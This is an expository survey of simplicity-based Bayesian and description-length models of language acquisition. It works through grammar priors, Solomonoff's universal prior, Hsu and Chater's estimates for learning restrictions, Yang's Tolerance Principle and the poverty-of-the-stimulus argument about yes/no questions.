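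Larger grammars are less probable because building them takes more choices. A grammar's probability also depends on the number of alternatives at each choice. If the grammar had a vocabulary of 30 symbols, each symbol in a rule would divide the prior by 30 instead of 3.

### Description length

The same idea can be expressed in bits. Identifying one of eight equally likely symbols takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits, and in general an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If L(h) is the number of bits needed to write down grammar h, a prior that favours short grammars is

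P(h) = 2^(−L(h)).

Chen's *Bayesian Grammar Induction for Language Modeling* traces this prior to Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Chen needed it because the grammar that makes a set of sentences most likely generates only those sentences.

Suppose a learner hears strings from aⁿbⁿ and writes grammars in a code that uses 3 bits per symbol. For each rule, it writes the right-hand side and an end marker, which also takes 3 bits. It omits the left-hand side, which is always S. A grammar that lists only the string "ab" takes three symbols, or 9 bits, and describing the data then takes no further bits because the grammar allows nothing else. The grammar S → aSb | ab takes seven symbols, or 21 bits. Its two options are equally likely, so each choice between them takes 1 bit. The string "ab" requires one choice, for a total of 22 bits.

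The table adds a third grammar, S → aS | bS | a | b, which generates every string of a's and b's. The grammar takes 30 bits to write, and each letter of the data takes 2 more bits to encode.

| Strings heard, once each | List of the strings | S → aSb \| ab | Any string of a's and b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 9 | 22 | 34 |
| ab, aabb | 26 | 24 | 42 |
| ab, aabb, aaabbb, aaaabbbb | 80 | 31 | 70 |

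After the two strings "ab" and "aabb", the list takes 24 bits to write, plus 1 bit per string to identify it. The rule still takes 21 bits, plus 1 bit for "ab" and 2 for "aabb". Every new string has to be spelled out in the list, but with the rule we only need to encode how many times to apply it. Adding "aaaaabbbbb" to the list would therefore take another 33 bits, while the rule can produce it with 5. The grammar that allows any string is also short, but it encodes the data inefficiently because it gives probability to strings like "bba" that never occur.

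Repetition can reverse the result, which is an example of the size principle. If the learner hears "ab" and "aabb" and then only more copies of "aabb", each copy adds 1 bit to the list's total and 2 bits to the rule's. After three more copies, the list's total is again the smaller, at 29 bits to the rule's 30.

*Unsupervised Language Acquisition* uses the same trade-off to find words in the unbroken string "themanonthemoon". The best grammar, at 40 bits, adds some words to the alphabet. It scores better than both a grammar with only single letters and a very long one that fits the string too closely.

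### When the shortest description is the most probable

Write L(d | h) for the number of bits needed to describe the data with the help of grammar h. If both parts of the description use code lengths that match probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | d) ∝ 2^(−L(h)) × 2^(−L(d | h)) = 2^(−[L(h) + L(d | h)]).

The grammar with the shortest total description therefore has the highest posterior. A grammar whose total description is k bits shorter than another's is 2ᵏ times as probable. After "ab" alone, the list is 2¹³, or 8,192, times as probable as the rule. After "aabb", the rule is four times as probable as the new list, and after all four strings it is more than 500 trillion times as probable.

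Conversely, any prior can be turned into a code that uses log₂(1/P(h)) bits for each hypothesis h. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a code that numbers the hypotheses and uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for number k. The first hypothesis takes 1 bit and the thousandth about 21, however complicated either is. The hypothesis with the shortest description is therefore the simplest only if the code gives shorter descriptions to simpler hypotheses.

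Finding the most probable hypothesis is also different from making the best prediction. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) gives the example of a coin that lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time. If the one-third hypothesis has a posterior probability of 2/3, choosing it gives heads a probability of 1/3. Averaging over both hypotheses gives (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9, which is the better prediction. A child who settled on the most probable grammar would similarly ignore the remaining probability of the others.

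The equivalence can also fail if the learner uses the shortest description that any program could provide. Suppose a thousand tosses all come up heads. If the coin is fair, this sequence has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a code based on that probability needs 1,000 bits. A program can describe the same sequence as "a thousand heads" in far fewer bits. Vitányi and Li show that the two methods agree when the data look random under each hypothesis considered and the hypotheses look typical of the prior. A thousand heads doesn't look random under the fair-coin hypothesis. The equation above applies to a two-part code, which describes a hypothesis and then the data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes this as the simplest of the codes that statisticians now use under the name "minimum description length".

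### Programs as hypotheses

Grammar notation limits a learner to languages that such grammars can generate. *One model for the learning of language* uses small computer programs as hypotheses instead, to test how much a learner could acquire without this limit. The programs combine a few basic operations, or primitives. For example, "pair" adds a character to a string, "first" returns a string's first character, "rest" returns everything after it, "if" chooses between two results, and "flip" makes a random choice. A program can also call itself, which lets it generate infinitely many strings.

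One program for aⁿbⁿ has three parts. The first produces a random number of a's. The second takes any string and adds one b to the end for each character in it. The third passes the first part's output to the second.

The prior again comes from a grammar that generates hypotheses. A 2017 draft of *One model for the learning of language* lists this grammar, in which a string expression can expand in eight ways. One program it can build is

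F(x) = pair(a, if(flip(0.7), ∅, F(∅))),

which writes an "a" and then either stops or calls itself to write another. (The symbol ∅ stands for the empty string.) Building this program takes six choices among the eight kinds of expression. It also takes a choice between two letters, a choice between two kinds of condition and a choice among five probabilities for "flip". If the options at each step are equally likely, the prior is (1/8)⁶ × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5. The draft also multiplies the prior by 1/2 for each function in a program. With one function, the result is about one in ten million, or 23 bits. Programs that keep calling themselves past a fixed limit get a prior of zero.

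This prior never mentions regular or context-free languages. A learner can move from one class to another just by finding a better program.

### Storing and reusing fragments

In an ordinary probabilistic grammar, each choice of rule is independent of earlier ones. A grammar that builds words letter by letter therefore gives "walking" the same probability the hundredth time as the first. In *Adaptor Grammars*, Johnson, Griffiths and Goldwater add a memory that makes structures the grammar has already built more likely to occur again.

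In a simple version, after n words the next one is a copy of a stored word with probability n/(n + b), and the grammar builds a new one with probability b/(n + b). It copies each stored word in proportion to how often that word has occurred. With b = 30, the chance of building a new word is one-half after 30 words and 3 per cent after 970. A more general version has a second setting, a, between 0 and 1. If the memory has m entries and entry k has occurred nₖ times, then

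P(reuse entry k) = (nₖ − a)/(n + b), P(build a new entry) = (ma + b)/(n + b).

Setting a to 0 gives the simple version, and setting it to 1 with no stored preference for reuse gives an ordinary grammar.

The memory can also hold parts of words. Suppose the grammar builds "walking" from the stem "walk" and the suffix "ing", and stores the whole word and both parts. It can then make "jumping" by building a new stem and reusing "ing", and "walked" by reusing "walk" and building "ed". Both parts of "jumped" are now in memory, so "jumped" is much more probable than a random string of six letters, even though it has never occurred. This prior over vocabularies favours reuse without specifying any words or how many there will be.

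Johnson and colleagues applied the simple version, with b = 30, to speech addressed to children, written as sounds with no spaces between words. The program found 51 per cent of the actual words, and 64 per cent of the words it proposed were correct. When tested on verbs from the *Wall Street Journal*, a version with stems and suffixes divided 70 per cent of occurrences correctly. Some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as dividing "eased" into "eas" and "ed", since the grammar can also use "eas" to form "easing".

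### Does simplicity depend on the notation?

The length of a grammar depends on the notation. Suppose the code in the worked example had another symbol, M, for the whole language aⁿbⁿ with the same probabilities as before. The grammar S → M would take 6 bits, and encoding "ab" would take 1 more. The total of 7 bits is less than the list's 9, so a learner with this notation would choose the infinite language after a single example. M could just as easily stand for aⁿbⁿ without the string that has seven of each letter, and the grammar for this odd language would then be equally short.

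*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a general way to alter a programming language so that one very short program produces any long string you choose, while the language's other programs stay unchanged. Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem.

Changing the number of bits per symbol matters much less than adding a symbol that already contains the answer. If every symbol in the worked example took 5 bits instead of 3, the list would still have the lower total after "ab", at 15 bits to the rule's 36, and the rule would still have the lower total after "aabb", at 38 bits to the list's 42. Perfors and colleagues likewise found that a wide range of settings for their geometric distributions led to the same conclusions.

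The usual reply to the objection is the invariance theorem. Call a programming language universal if it can express any computation, and let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program in language U that produces the string x. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program in U that can run any program written in V. Putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the interpreter's length. Similarly, K_V(x) exceeds K_U(x) by at most the length of an interpreter for U written in V. Neither interpreter depends on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to LISP and Python, and notes that the constant may be large but doesn't matter for long enough strings.

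A child's evidence on a particular point of grammar may be too short to outweigh the choice of description language. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Even a few hundred bits can be decisive. For example, English speakers can shorten "is" in "he's taller than she is", but they can't say "he is taller than she's". Suppose a grammar without this restriction gives the full and shortened forms equal probability at the end of such sentences. Each full form then takes 1 bit more to encode than under a grammar with the restriction, so a child would need to hear a few hundred such sentences to offset a difference of a few hundred bits.

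If a child hears 50 such sentences a year, the restriction saves 50 bits a year. A notation in which the restriction takes 500 more bits to state would delay learning by ten years. The child hears millions of other words in that time, but they don't help if both grammars describe them equally well. The theorem doesn't rule out much longer delays, because the constant can be arbitrarily large (*A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations*, 2016). A change of notation can also shift a comparison between two grammars by up to twice the constant, because it may lengthen one and shorten the other.

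Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) accept this limitation in *Language Learning From Positive Evidence, Reconsidered*. The theorem is enough for their proofs about what a learner eventually achieves, but they call the choice of notation "crucial for making learning practically feasible". The theorem also applies only to universal languages, so it guarantees nothing about notations that can express only parameter settings or context-free grammars.

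Researchers have looked for a naturally simple universal language that would settle which one to use. One proposal is to accept only languages that have a short interpreter in some reference language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that it may be easier to argue for a natural way of encoding programs than for a natural machine to run them, but says that this doesn't solve the problem.

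In a theory of human learning, the notation has to match the one people use, even if it isn't natural in any absolute sense. Choosing a notation therefore amounts to a claim about people's minds. For example, in a 1980 passage that Perfors and colleagues quote, Chomsky proposed that children's notation for grammatical rules can't express the property "leftmost", even though counting from the left seems simpler to an outsider.

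The primitives in *One model for the learning of language* also involve claims of this kind. The published version includes an operation, "insert", that was not in the 2017 draft. It puts one string into the middle of another, so languages in which related words are far apart have short programs. Yang and Piantadosi defend their primitives by pointing out that models of how people learn concepts outside language use them too. They say it is an empirical question which measure of simplicity is psychologically accurate. If two notations differ on which of two patterns is simpler, they also lead to different predictions about which one people will learn from fewer examples.

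## Is a general preference for simplicity enough to learn a language?

A learner that can consider every computer program has the broadest hypothesis space possible for a computer. Its prior needs only a preference for short programs, with nothing about nouns, verbs or phrases. If such a learner could acquire English from the speech that children hear, the case for innate knowledge of grammar would be much weaker. An idealised version of this learner provably learns the language eventually. It's much less clear whether a learner with limited time and memory could do so within a childhood.

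### A prior over everything computable

Chater and Vitányi introduce Solomonoff's prior with a variation on the monkey at a typewriter. A monkey that hits typewriter keys at random is equally likely to produce any string of a given length. If the monkey instead types into a computer that runs whatever it types as a program, strings that have short programs come out far more often than strings that don't. For example, a string of "10" repeated a million times has a very short program, so it is vastly more probable than a typical string of two million digits.

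To make this exact, let the computer read a stream of coin flips and write an output that it can never erase. A program y that is l(y) bits long has probability 2^(−l(y)) of turning up by chance. The universal prior of a string x is the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with x:

λ(x) = Σ 2^(−l(y)),

where each program counts only up to the point at which it has produced x. A learner that has seen x gives the next digit a probability of λ(x0)/λ(x) of being 0. Any text can be written in 0s and 1s, so the same formula predicts words. The learner never settles on one grammar. It averages the predictions of all the programs that fit, and the shortest ones count most.

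Now suppose that speech comes from some process that a computer could simulate with the help of coin flips. Call its probability distribution μ, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Let sₙ be the expected squared difference between the learner's probability for the nth digit and the true one. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ).

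The sum on the left never ends, but the total is finite, so the expected error must shrink towards zero.

The proof relies on the fact that the computer can produce x by first reading the shortest program for μ, which has probability 2^(−K(μ)), and then behaving as μ does. Therefore λ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every x. This means that a learner using λ needs at most K(μ) more bits to encode the speech it hears than one that knew the true probabilities from the start, however much speech there is. Bad predictions add to these extra bits, so the limit on the bits also limits the total error. If the shortest program for μ is 10,000 bits long, the total squared error is at most about 3,466, so the learner should expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 347,000 digits in total.

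### What the ideal learner gets right

Chater and Vitányi used this result to work out how well the learner would judge grammaticality. Suppose the learner guesses each word before it arrives, and gives a total probability of Δ to words that would make the sentence ungrammatical. Those words never occur, so the learner uses at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) extra bits on average to encode the word that does occur. This is never less than 1.44 × Δ. The learner can use only K(μ) extra bits in all, so the expected number of ungrammatical guesses over an endless stream of speech is at most K(μ)/1.44, or about 0.69 × K(μ). For the 10,000-bit source, that is fewer than 7,000 guesses, or fewer than one in 1,400 over ten million words.

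The learner also gives every possible sentence a nonzero probability, because its prior gives some probability to every computable source. That probability could still be far too low, even for a common sentence, but Chater and Vitányi show that the expected number of words whose probability the learner underestimates by a factor of f or more is at most K(μ)/log₂(f/e), for any f greater than e (about 2.718). With f = 100 and the same source, the limit is about 1,900 words.

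A learner that can predict what people will say next can also speak, by choosing words according to its predictions. As it hears more, its probability of producing a given continuation of a conversation approaches the probability that another speaker would produce it, provided that true probability stays above some fixed minimum. Such a learner would say only what others might have said. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that real speakers also want to express their own beliefs and goals.

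These results undermine a common argument for innate constraints. English speakers accept "who do you think will win" but reject "who do you think that will win". Crain and Lillo-Martin argue in a textbook that such a constraint must be innate, because it only rules sentences out and so children can't learn it from the sentences they hear. But a learner that kept expecting the bad sentence would waste bits each time a speaker could have used it but didn't, and the total would eventually exceed the limit.

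The theorems assume less than Horning's did, because sentences can depend on earlier ones in any computable way and nobody has to supply a list of grammars. But the theorems assume that the speech contains no mistakes. They also define success as predicting what people are likely to say, so the learner could be wrong about infinitely many sentences that nobody says. Chater and Vitányi think this is realistic, since any two native speakers probably disagree about infinitely many sentences too.

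The ideal learner is uncomputable, which means no program can calculate its predictions. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and no general method can identify all of them, so nobody can determine exactly which programs contribute to λ(x). A computer can get closer to the answer by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close it is. Chater and Vitányi leave open whether a learner that approximates λ would do almost as well or learn hardly anything.

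The results also don't show how quickly a child could learn. They limit the total number of errors but not when they occur, and K(μ) covers everything that affects what people say, including their knowledge of the world. If describing all this took 100 million bits, the limit on ungrammatical guesses would be 69 million, which is more than the number of words a child hears in ten years (about 60 million). The theorems therefore refute the claim that no amount of correct speech could be enough, but they don't show that children hear enough.

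### How much speech does a restriction need?

Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, estimated how much English a learner needs to hear to acquire each of 19 restrictions. For each one, they compared two grammars that differed only in whether they included the restriction. The learner adopts the restriction once it saves more bits in encoding sentences than it adds to the grammar. They converted the number of sentences needed into years by counting how often such sentences occur in large collections of English and assuming that a child hears six million words a year.

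For example, English speakers say "I gave the museum some money" but not "I donated the museum some money". A grammar that treats the two verbs alike assigns the form with "to" a probability of only about 20 per cent. Each "donated some money to the museum" then takes log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, to specify which form the speaker used. A grammar with the restriction needs no bits for this, because "donate" allows only one form. When the effect on "give" is included, the restriction saves between 2.6 and 4.9 bits for each use of "donate", depending on the collection. Stating the restriction takes 45 bits if the child's whole grammar contains 200 symbols, and 90 bits if it contains 100,000. The learner therefore needs to hear "donate" between 9 and 34 times.

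The table gives the range of estimates for six of the restrictions.

| What the child must not say | Cost in bits | Bits saved per use | Uses needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jimmy is shorter than she's" | 112–202 | 0.9–3.7 | 30–237 | 0.2 at most |
| "I donated the library a book" | 45–90 | 2.6–4.9 | 9–34 | 0.7–2.5 |
| "I fell the ball" | 45–90 | 0.3–1.2 | 39–283 | 0.6–2.4 |
| "I'm gonna the store" | 112–202 | 0.1–1.0 | 108–3,298 | 0.3–59 |
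| "Who do you think that called mom?" | 248–417 | 0.05–0.3 | 984–7,900 | 11–757 |
| "Which team do you wanna win?" | 158–283 | 0–0.4 | 386–10,185 | 322–38,442 |

The restriction on "wanna" is hard to learn because a child would hear at most about one relevant question a year. In one of the collections, the restriction saved nothing. The restriction on "that" is hard to learn because speakers leave out "that" about 95 per cent of the time even where they could include it, so its absence elsewhere is barely noticeable. The estimates for "gonna" vary mainly with the source. In speech addressed to children, the word is common enough for the learner to acquire the restriction within seven months, but one collection of mostly written American English gives an estimate of 32 to 58 years.

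The choice of notation also matters less for more common constructions. In speech to children, the relevant uses of "is" occur about 6,700 times a year, and knowing the restriction saves 2.9 bits each time. Even if a different notation made this restriction 500 bits longer, it would delay learning by only about nine days. For "wanna", the same 500 bits would add roughly a thousand years.

English-speaking adults know the restriction on "wanna", so they must have learned it in some way other than the one this calculation assumes. Hsu and Chater suggest that it might follow from a more general rule with more frequent evidence, or that children might use intonation, the situation or an innate bias. Their figures don't show which of these explanations is right. The figures also understate the difficulty of learning in one respect, because the learner is given both grammars and never has to come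 up with the restriction.

Some evidence suggests that children's learning follows the same order. In a 2004 study, Theakston asked eight-year-olds whether sentences that misused certain verbs were acceptable. For the eight verbs that Hsu and Chater had also analysed, the children were more likely to reject the misuse when the calculation predicted that the restriction would be easier to learn. The only clear outlier was "pour". Verb frequency predicted the children's answers less well, with "fall" as a second outlier. The sample of verbs is small, but the result suggests that the calculation captures something that frequency alone does not.

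### The Tolerance Principle

Charles Yang, who proposed the variational learner, doubts that children can learn much from what they don't hear. In a collection of five million words spoken to children, the verbs "ship" and "deliver" never appear in the pattern of "gave the museum some money". He judges the pattern ungrammatical with "deliver", but it's fine with "ship", as in "John shipped Bill his purchase", and the adults didn't happen to use it. Children also produce errors like "I said her no", even though "say" is one of the most common verbs in English and adults always use it with "to".

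Yang's alternative is the Tolerance Principle. Suppose a rule could apply to N items that a child knows, such as verbs, and e of them are exceptions. The child will extend the rule to new items if and only if

e ≤ N / ln N.

For 100 items the limit is 21.7 exceptions, which Yang rounds to 22. The limit is 4 for 10 items and 145 for 1,000, so a rule can have a larger share of exceptions when the vocabulary is small. If there are too many exceptions, the child looks for a narrower rule, and if none works, memorises the items one by one.

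Of the 200 verbs that adults most often use in the past tense with children, 76 are irregular. The limit for 200 verbs is about 38 exceptions, so a child who knew only these verbs would have to memorise "walked" just like "went". A boy named Adam was first recorded applying "-ed" to an irregular verb shortly before he turned three, when he said "What dat feeled like?" By then he had used 300 different verbs, of which 57 were irregular. The limit for 300 verbs is 53, so he should not yet have had the rule. Yang suggests that the recordings missed some of Adam's regular verbs, which tend to be rarer. That is plausible, but the recorded counts fit the prediction only approximately.

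The principle can also explain why children make errors like "I said her no" and later stop. In speech to children, Yang found 49 verbs that describe causing someone to have something, and 38 of them appeared in the pattern of "gave the museum some money". The other 11 are within the limit of about 12, so the child extends the pattern to all such verbs. Among 92 verbs that most adults know, 50 allow the pattern and 42 do not, which is more than the new limit of 20, so the general rule fails.

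The two accounts differ in what counts as evidence. For a learner that minimises description length, every further use of "donate" with "to" strengthens the restriction. Under the Tolerance Principle, "donate" counts once, however often the child hears it. Errors with a verb as common as "say" favour Yang's account. Description length more easily explains the differences between verbs in the eight-year-olds' judgements, since a count of verbs gives no obvious reason for them. Yang's account still relies partly on learning from absence, because verbs the child hasn't heard in the pattern count against the rule. It also requires the child to group verbs by meaning before counting them, so something else has to determine which groups the child considers.

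### Learning a program from a few strings

*One model for the learning of language* tests a learner that must construct its own rules. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi gave it 74 formal languages, including 17 based on artificial languages from other research and one with a simplified English grammar. The learner's primitives include operations for taking strings apart and joining them, tests for whether two strings are the same, the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", and random choice from a set. A function can call another function and remember its own earlier random choices. The prior again favours short programs.

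The likelihood also matters, because the learner has to find good programs as well as recognise them. Suppose it is given "ab", "aab" and "aaab", and has so far found a program that generates "a", "aa" and "aaa". Without noise, these data have zero probability under that program, so it would score no better than one that gets every string completely wrong. Yang and Piantadosi therefore assume that noise sometimes deletes characters from the end of a string and adds others, each with a fixed probability. The program then assigns some probability to "aaab", because adding "b" to "aaa" produces it. This is called a prefix likelihood, because it rewards a program for getting the beginning of a string right. It lets the learner improve a program step by step.

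Yang and Piantadosi scored their learner by comparing the 25 most probable strings of each program it found with the 25 most frequent strings of the target language, giving more weight to programs with a higher posterior. The learner succeeded on most of the languages, often from fewer than ten strings. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, its score was nearly perfect after about ten strings, while a learner that only memorised would have needed about 100,000. So few strings can be enough because most programs make any particular string very unlikely, so each example rules out many of them.

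The English-like grammar has six symbols, each standing for a part of speech. It allows prepositional phrases, strings of adjectives, and clauses inside other clauses. The learner found a close approximation of the grammar after a few hundred examples.

It also found the infinite language {a, aa, aaa, …} easier to learn than the finite language {a, aa, aaa}. The code from the earlier worked example, with three bits per symbol, shows why. The grammar S → aS | a generates the infinite language and takes 15 bits, while a list of the three strings takes 27. If the three strings are equally common, the grammar uses an average of 2 bits to encode each one and the list uses 1.58, so the list needs 29 examples to make up for its extra length. Until then, the learner will believe that the language is infinite, whereas a learner following the subset principle would choose the finite language.

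The learner had difficulty with the language of all strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which its primitives can't express concisely. It failed to learn a language in which a string is repeated as many times as it has letters, as in "abab". It only approximated a small network of English auxiliary verbs, which generates phrases like "may have been being given", and it had some trouble with a simple finite language from an experiment by Braine. Recognising the last two languages takes very little memory, but their programs are long. How hard a language is for this learner therefore depends more on the length of its program than on its class in the Chomsky hierarchy.

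Kodner, Caplan and Yang, in *Another model not for the learning of language*, criticise the way the learner was scored. Researchers normally test a model on data it didn't learn from, so that it gets no credit for memorising. This objection is weaker for the smallest samples. The test uses the 25 most common strings, and a learner given only ten strings can't have memorised all 25, so it must have generalised to score well. After thousands of strings, a high score is less evidence of generalisation. At any sample size, the test gives little evidence of whether the learner is right about long, rare strings.

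### Could a real learner find the right grammar?

A learner who can consider every program can have less built in than one born with a single grammar. Yang and Piantadosi illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. The phrase "all possible books" describes the whole library, while describing one typical book would take about as many words as the book contains. Similarly, a hypothesis space of all programs is very easy to specify, though that doesn't make it easy to find the right program in it.

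A 23-bit program turns up about once in eight million random draws from the prior, and a 46-bit program about once in 70 trillion. Partial credit makes the search far more efficient than random drawing, but it still took up to seven days per language on a collection of servers. Hsu and Chater compared only two grammars at a time because searching through all possible grammars is unmanageable with realistic amounts of speech.

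Yang and Piantadosi don't claim that people search in the same way as their program. Defenders of Bayesian models often say that the mind only approximates the ideal answer. But many problems of Bayesian inference are intractable, meaning that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object to the defense from approximation, citing proofs that even approximate answers to these problems are intractable to compute.

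These proofs concern the general problem, much as Gold's theorem concerns the least helpful order of sentences, so particular cases may still be easy. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) discusses inference about variables that depend on one another. Exact inference is feasible if each variable has few possible values and the pattern of dependence is close to a branching tree, but much less is known about when approximation is feasible.

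A defender of the simplicity account therefore has to explain why the child's problem is one of the easy cases. If children manage because they consider only certain kinds of grammar, that is a further bias, and the preference for simplicity isn't enough by itself. The preference might be enough if ordinary speech leads a general search to good grammars quickly, but nobody has yet shown that it does so for a whole human language.

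### Toy languages and languages that nobody speaks

The strings in the 74 languages have no meaning, and the simplified English grammar has only six symbols, while a child learns thousands of words. Yang and Piantadosi say they don't know how to extend their model to a vocabulary of that size. They also haven't tested it on the detailed restrictions that linguists most often attribute to innate knowledge, though they suspect that many of these are facts about meaning and use. In their view, anyone who claims that some knowledge is specific to language should identify something that a working general learner fails to acquire. The restriction on "wanna", as Hsu and Chater formulate it, may be an example. Likewise, we can't conclude that a general learner acquires these restrictions until someone has tested it on them.

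Another objection is that a learner open to every program will learn too much. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), some grammatical rules appear in no known language. Charles Yang notes that neither children nor adults naturally learn every artificial language, though researchers disagree about whether the reason is specific to language. Yang and Piantadosi's model learned a language consisting of the strings "ab", "ababb", "ababbabbb" and so on, where each run of b's is one longer than the last. They concede that this pattern may be unlike anything a human language needs.

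Defenders of a general preference for simplicity reply that any learner with infinitely many hypotheses can acquire languages that don't exist, because only finitely many languages exist. A language may also not exist because it would be of little use. A language with just two sentences, "a" and "b", has a very short program, but its speakers couldn't say much. Most other possible languages have such long programs that a learner that prefers short ones would never find them, so children's failure to learn some patterns doesn't prove that children have a constraint specific to language.

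These replies can explain why languages lack rules that are useless or complicated, but not why they would lack a rule that is both useful and easy to state. If people also struggled to learn such a rule in an experiment, while the model learned it from a few examples, the model's prior would differ from theirs.

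## Must children know in advance that sentences are built from phrases?

A child learning to ask yes/no questions in English could try the simple rule of moving the first auxiliary in a statement to the front. (Auxiliaries are verbs like "is", "can" and "has" that can come before the subject in a question.) This rule turns "the boy is smiling" into "is the boy smiling?", and it works for nearly every yes/no question that adults ask small children. It fails for "the boy who is smiling is happy", where it produces "is the boy who smiling is happy?" English speakers instead move the auxiliary of the main clause and say "is the boy who is smiling happy?" Their rule depends on phrases, since "the boy who is smiling" has to count as one unit, however many words it contains.

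Children seem to avoid the simpler rule. *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Legate and Yang, 2002) describes a 1987 experiment in which Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children aged three to five question a character called Jabba. When the experimenters said "ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", no child moved the wrong auxiliary. Other evidence is less clear. Children sometimes ask questions like "is the man who is hungry is ordering dinner?", and a 2008 study by Ben Ambridge and colleagues found that six- and seven-year-olds occasionally produce errors such as "can the boy who run fast can jump high?"

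### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky argued that children couldn't have worked out the phrase-based rule just from what they hear. This is the best-known case of the poverty of the stimulus argument. Pearl (2021) explains the "poverty" as ambiguity that the data cannot resolve. Perfors and colleagues divide the argument into steps, which for yes/no questions are roughly as follows:

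1. Children ask "is the boy who is smiling happy?" and not "is the boy who smiling is happy?"
2. To do this, they must have grasped a rule that refers to phrases.
3. No reasonable learner could arrive at this rule from the speech that children hear and nothing else.
4. Therefore, some more abstract knowledge guides them, such as the knowledge that grammatical rules apply to phrases.
5. Children could not learn this abstract knowledge, or could not learn it before the rule itself.
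6. Therefore, the abstract knowledge is innate.

The first four steps show only that children need some bias, which is true of any learner. The argument needs the fifth step to conclude that this bias is innate. Even then, what is innate might not be specific to language, because limits on memory or a general way of organising sequences could have the same effect. A nativist about grammar also has to show that no such general feature of the mind would be enough.

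Biologists make similar inferences about other animals. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Chomsky and colleagues, 2011) gives an example. Researchers let young bees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. On their first heavily overcast morning, the bees still found the food, and their dances in the hive indicated the right direction relative to a sun they couldn't see. Because the researchers had controlled what the bees saw, they could be sure the bees had no experience of where the sun is in the morning. The bees must therefore have had some expectation about its path. Linguists can't control what children hear, so they have to count what adults say to them.

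### How often do children hear the decisive questions?

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, examined four arguments of this kind and concluded that none held up. For yes/no questions, they disputed the claim that children never hear the decisive examples. Their decisive examples also included questions like "where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?", in which the speaker has moved the main clause's "is" and left the relative clause's "was" in place. They found at least five decisive examples in the first 500 questions of a collection from the *Wall Street Journal*, and three in one recording of a girl named Nina.

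Legate and Yang checked all 56 of Nina's recordings. Adults asked her 20,651 questions, of which 14, or 0.068 per cent, were decisive. For a boy named Adam, the count was 4 out of 8,889, or 0.045 per cent. All 18 began with a word like "where" or "what", so none of the 66,871 sentences that adults said to the two children was a decisive yes/no question.

To judge whether this was enough, Legate and Yang compared it with children's evidence that English sentences need a subject, which they also learn by about the age of three. The sentences that teach them this, like "there is a car coming", made up about 1.2 per cent of a sample of adult speech. The decisive questions made up about 0.03 per cent of all the sentences addressed to Nina, making them some forty times rarer. Legate and Yang concluded that children can't be learning both things in the same way.

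This comparison is informative only if one example provides about as much evidence in each case. A child who hears six million words a year, in sentences averaging six words, hears a million sentences. At the rate in Nina's recordings, about 300 of them would be decisive. That could be plenty for a Bayesian learner choosing between two rules, if one of them makes such sentences very improbable. Legate and Yang point out that a learner without prior knowledge would have many more rules to consider, such as moving the last auxiliary or the one whose position in the sentence is a prime number. A preference for simplicity would count heavily against the prime-number rule, but not against moving the first or last auxiliary.

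Children might also choose the right question without having any rule, contrary to the second step of the argument. One program, which only counted pairs of adjacent words in speech to children, preferred the correct question in 96 of 100 test pairs. Berwick and colleagues reproduced this result, then gave "who" and "that" separate labels wherever they introduced a relative clause. The score fell to 69. The program had been relying partly on how often "who is" occurs in simple questions like "who is that?", so its success depended on English using the same word for two purposes. (Researchers have also tested neural networks on these questions.)

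### Comparing whole grammars

Perfors and colleagues argue that children could learn that sentences are built from phrases before they learn specific rules, such as how to form complex questions. Few sentences directly show how to form these questions, but every sentence provides some evidence about whether the language has phrase structure. A learner could therefore discover phrase structure from ordinary sentences and then apply it to questions they have never heard.

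Their learner can represent grammars with and without phrase structure from the start, and only has to learn which kind suits the language. Pearl similarly argues in *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar* that statistical learning can help a child choose among hypotheses but can't supply them.

The learner considers four types of grammar and gives each type the same prior probability. The first is a list of every kind of sentence in the data. The second, the "one-state" grammar, lets any part of speech follow any other. The third type, regular grammars, builds a sentence one word at a time, and the researchers designed three of these, from small and loose to large and precise. The fourth type, context-free grammars, allows a phrase to appear as a unit in different places, and the researchers designed two of these. Within each type, the prior favours shorter grammars.

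The data were sentences that adults said to Adam when he was between two and five years old. Perfors and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the dog chased a cat" became "determiner noun verb determiner noun". They removed ungrammatical sentences and some complicated ones, such as those with conjunctions or certain subordinate clauses. This left 21,671 sentences, or tokens, which followed 2,336 different patterns, or types. In the main analysis, each pattern counted once, however often it occurred.

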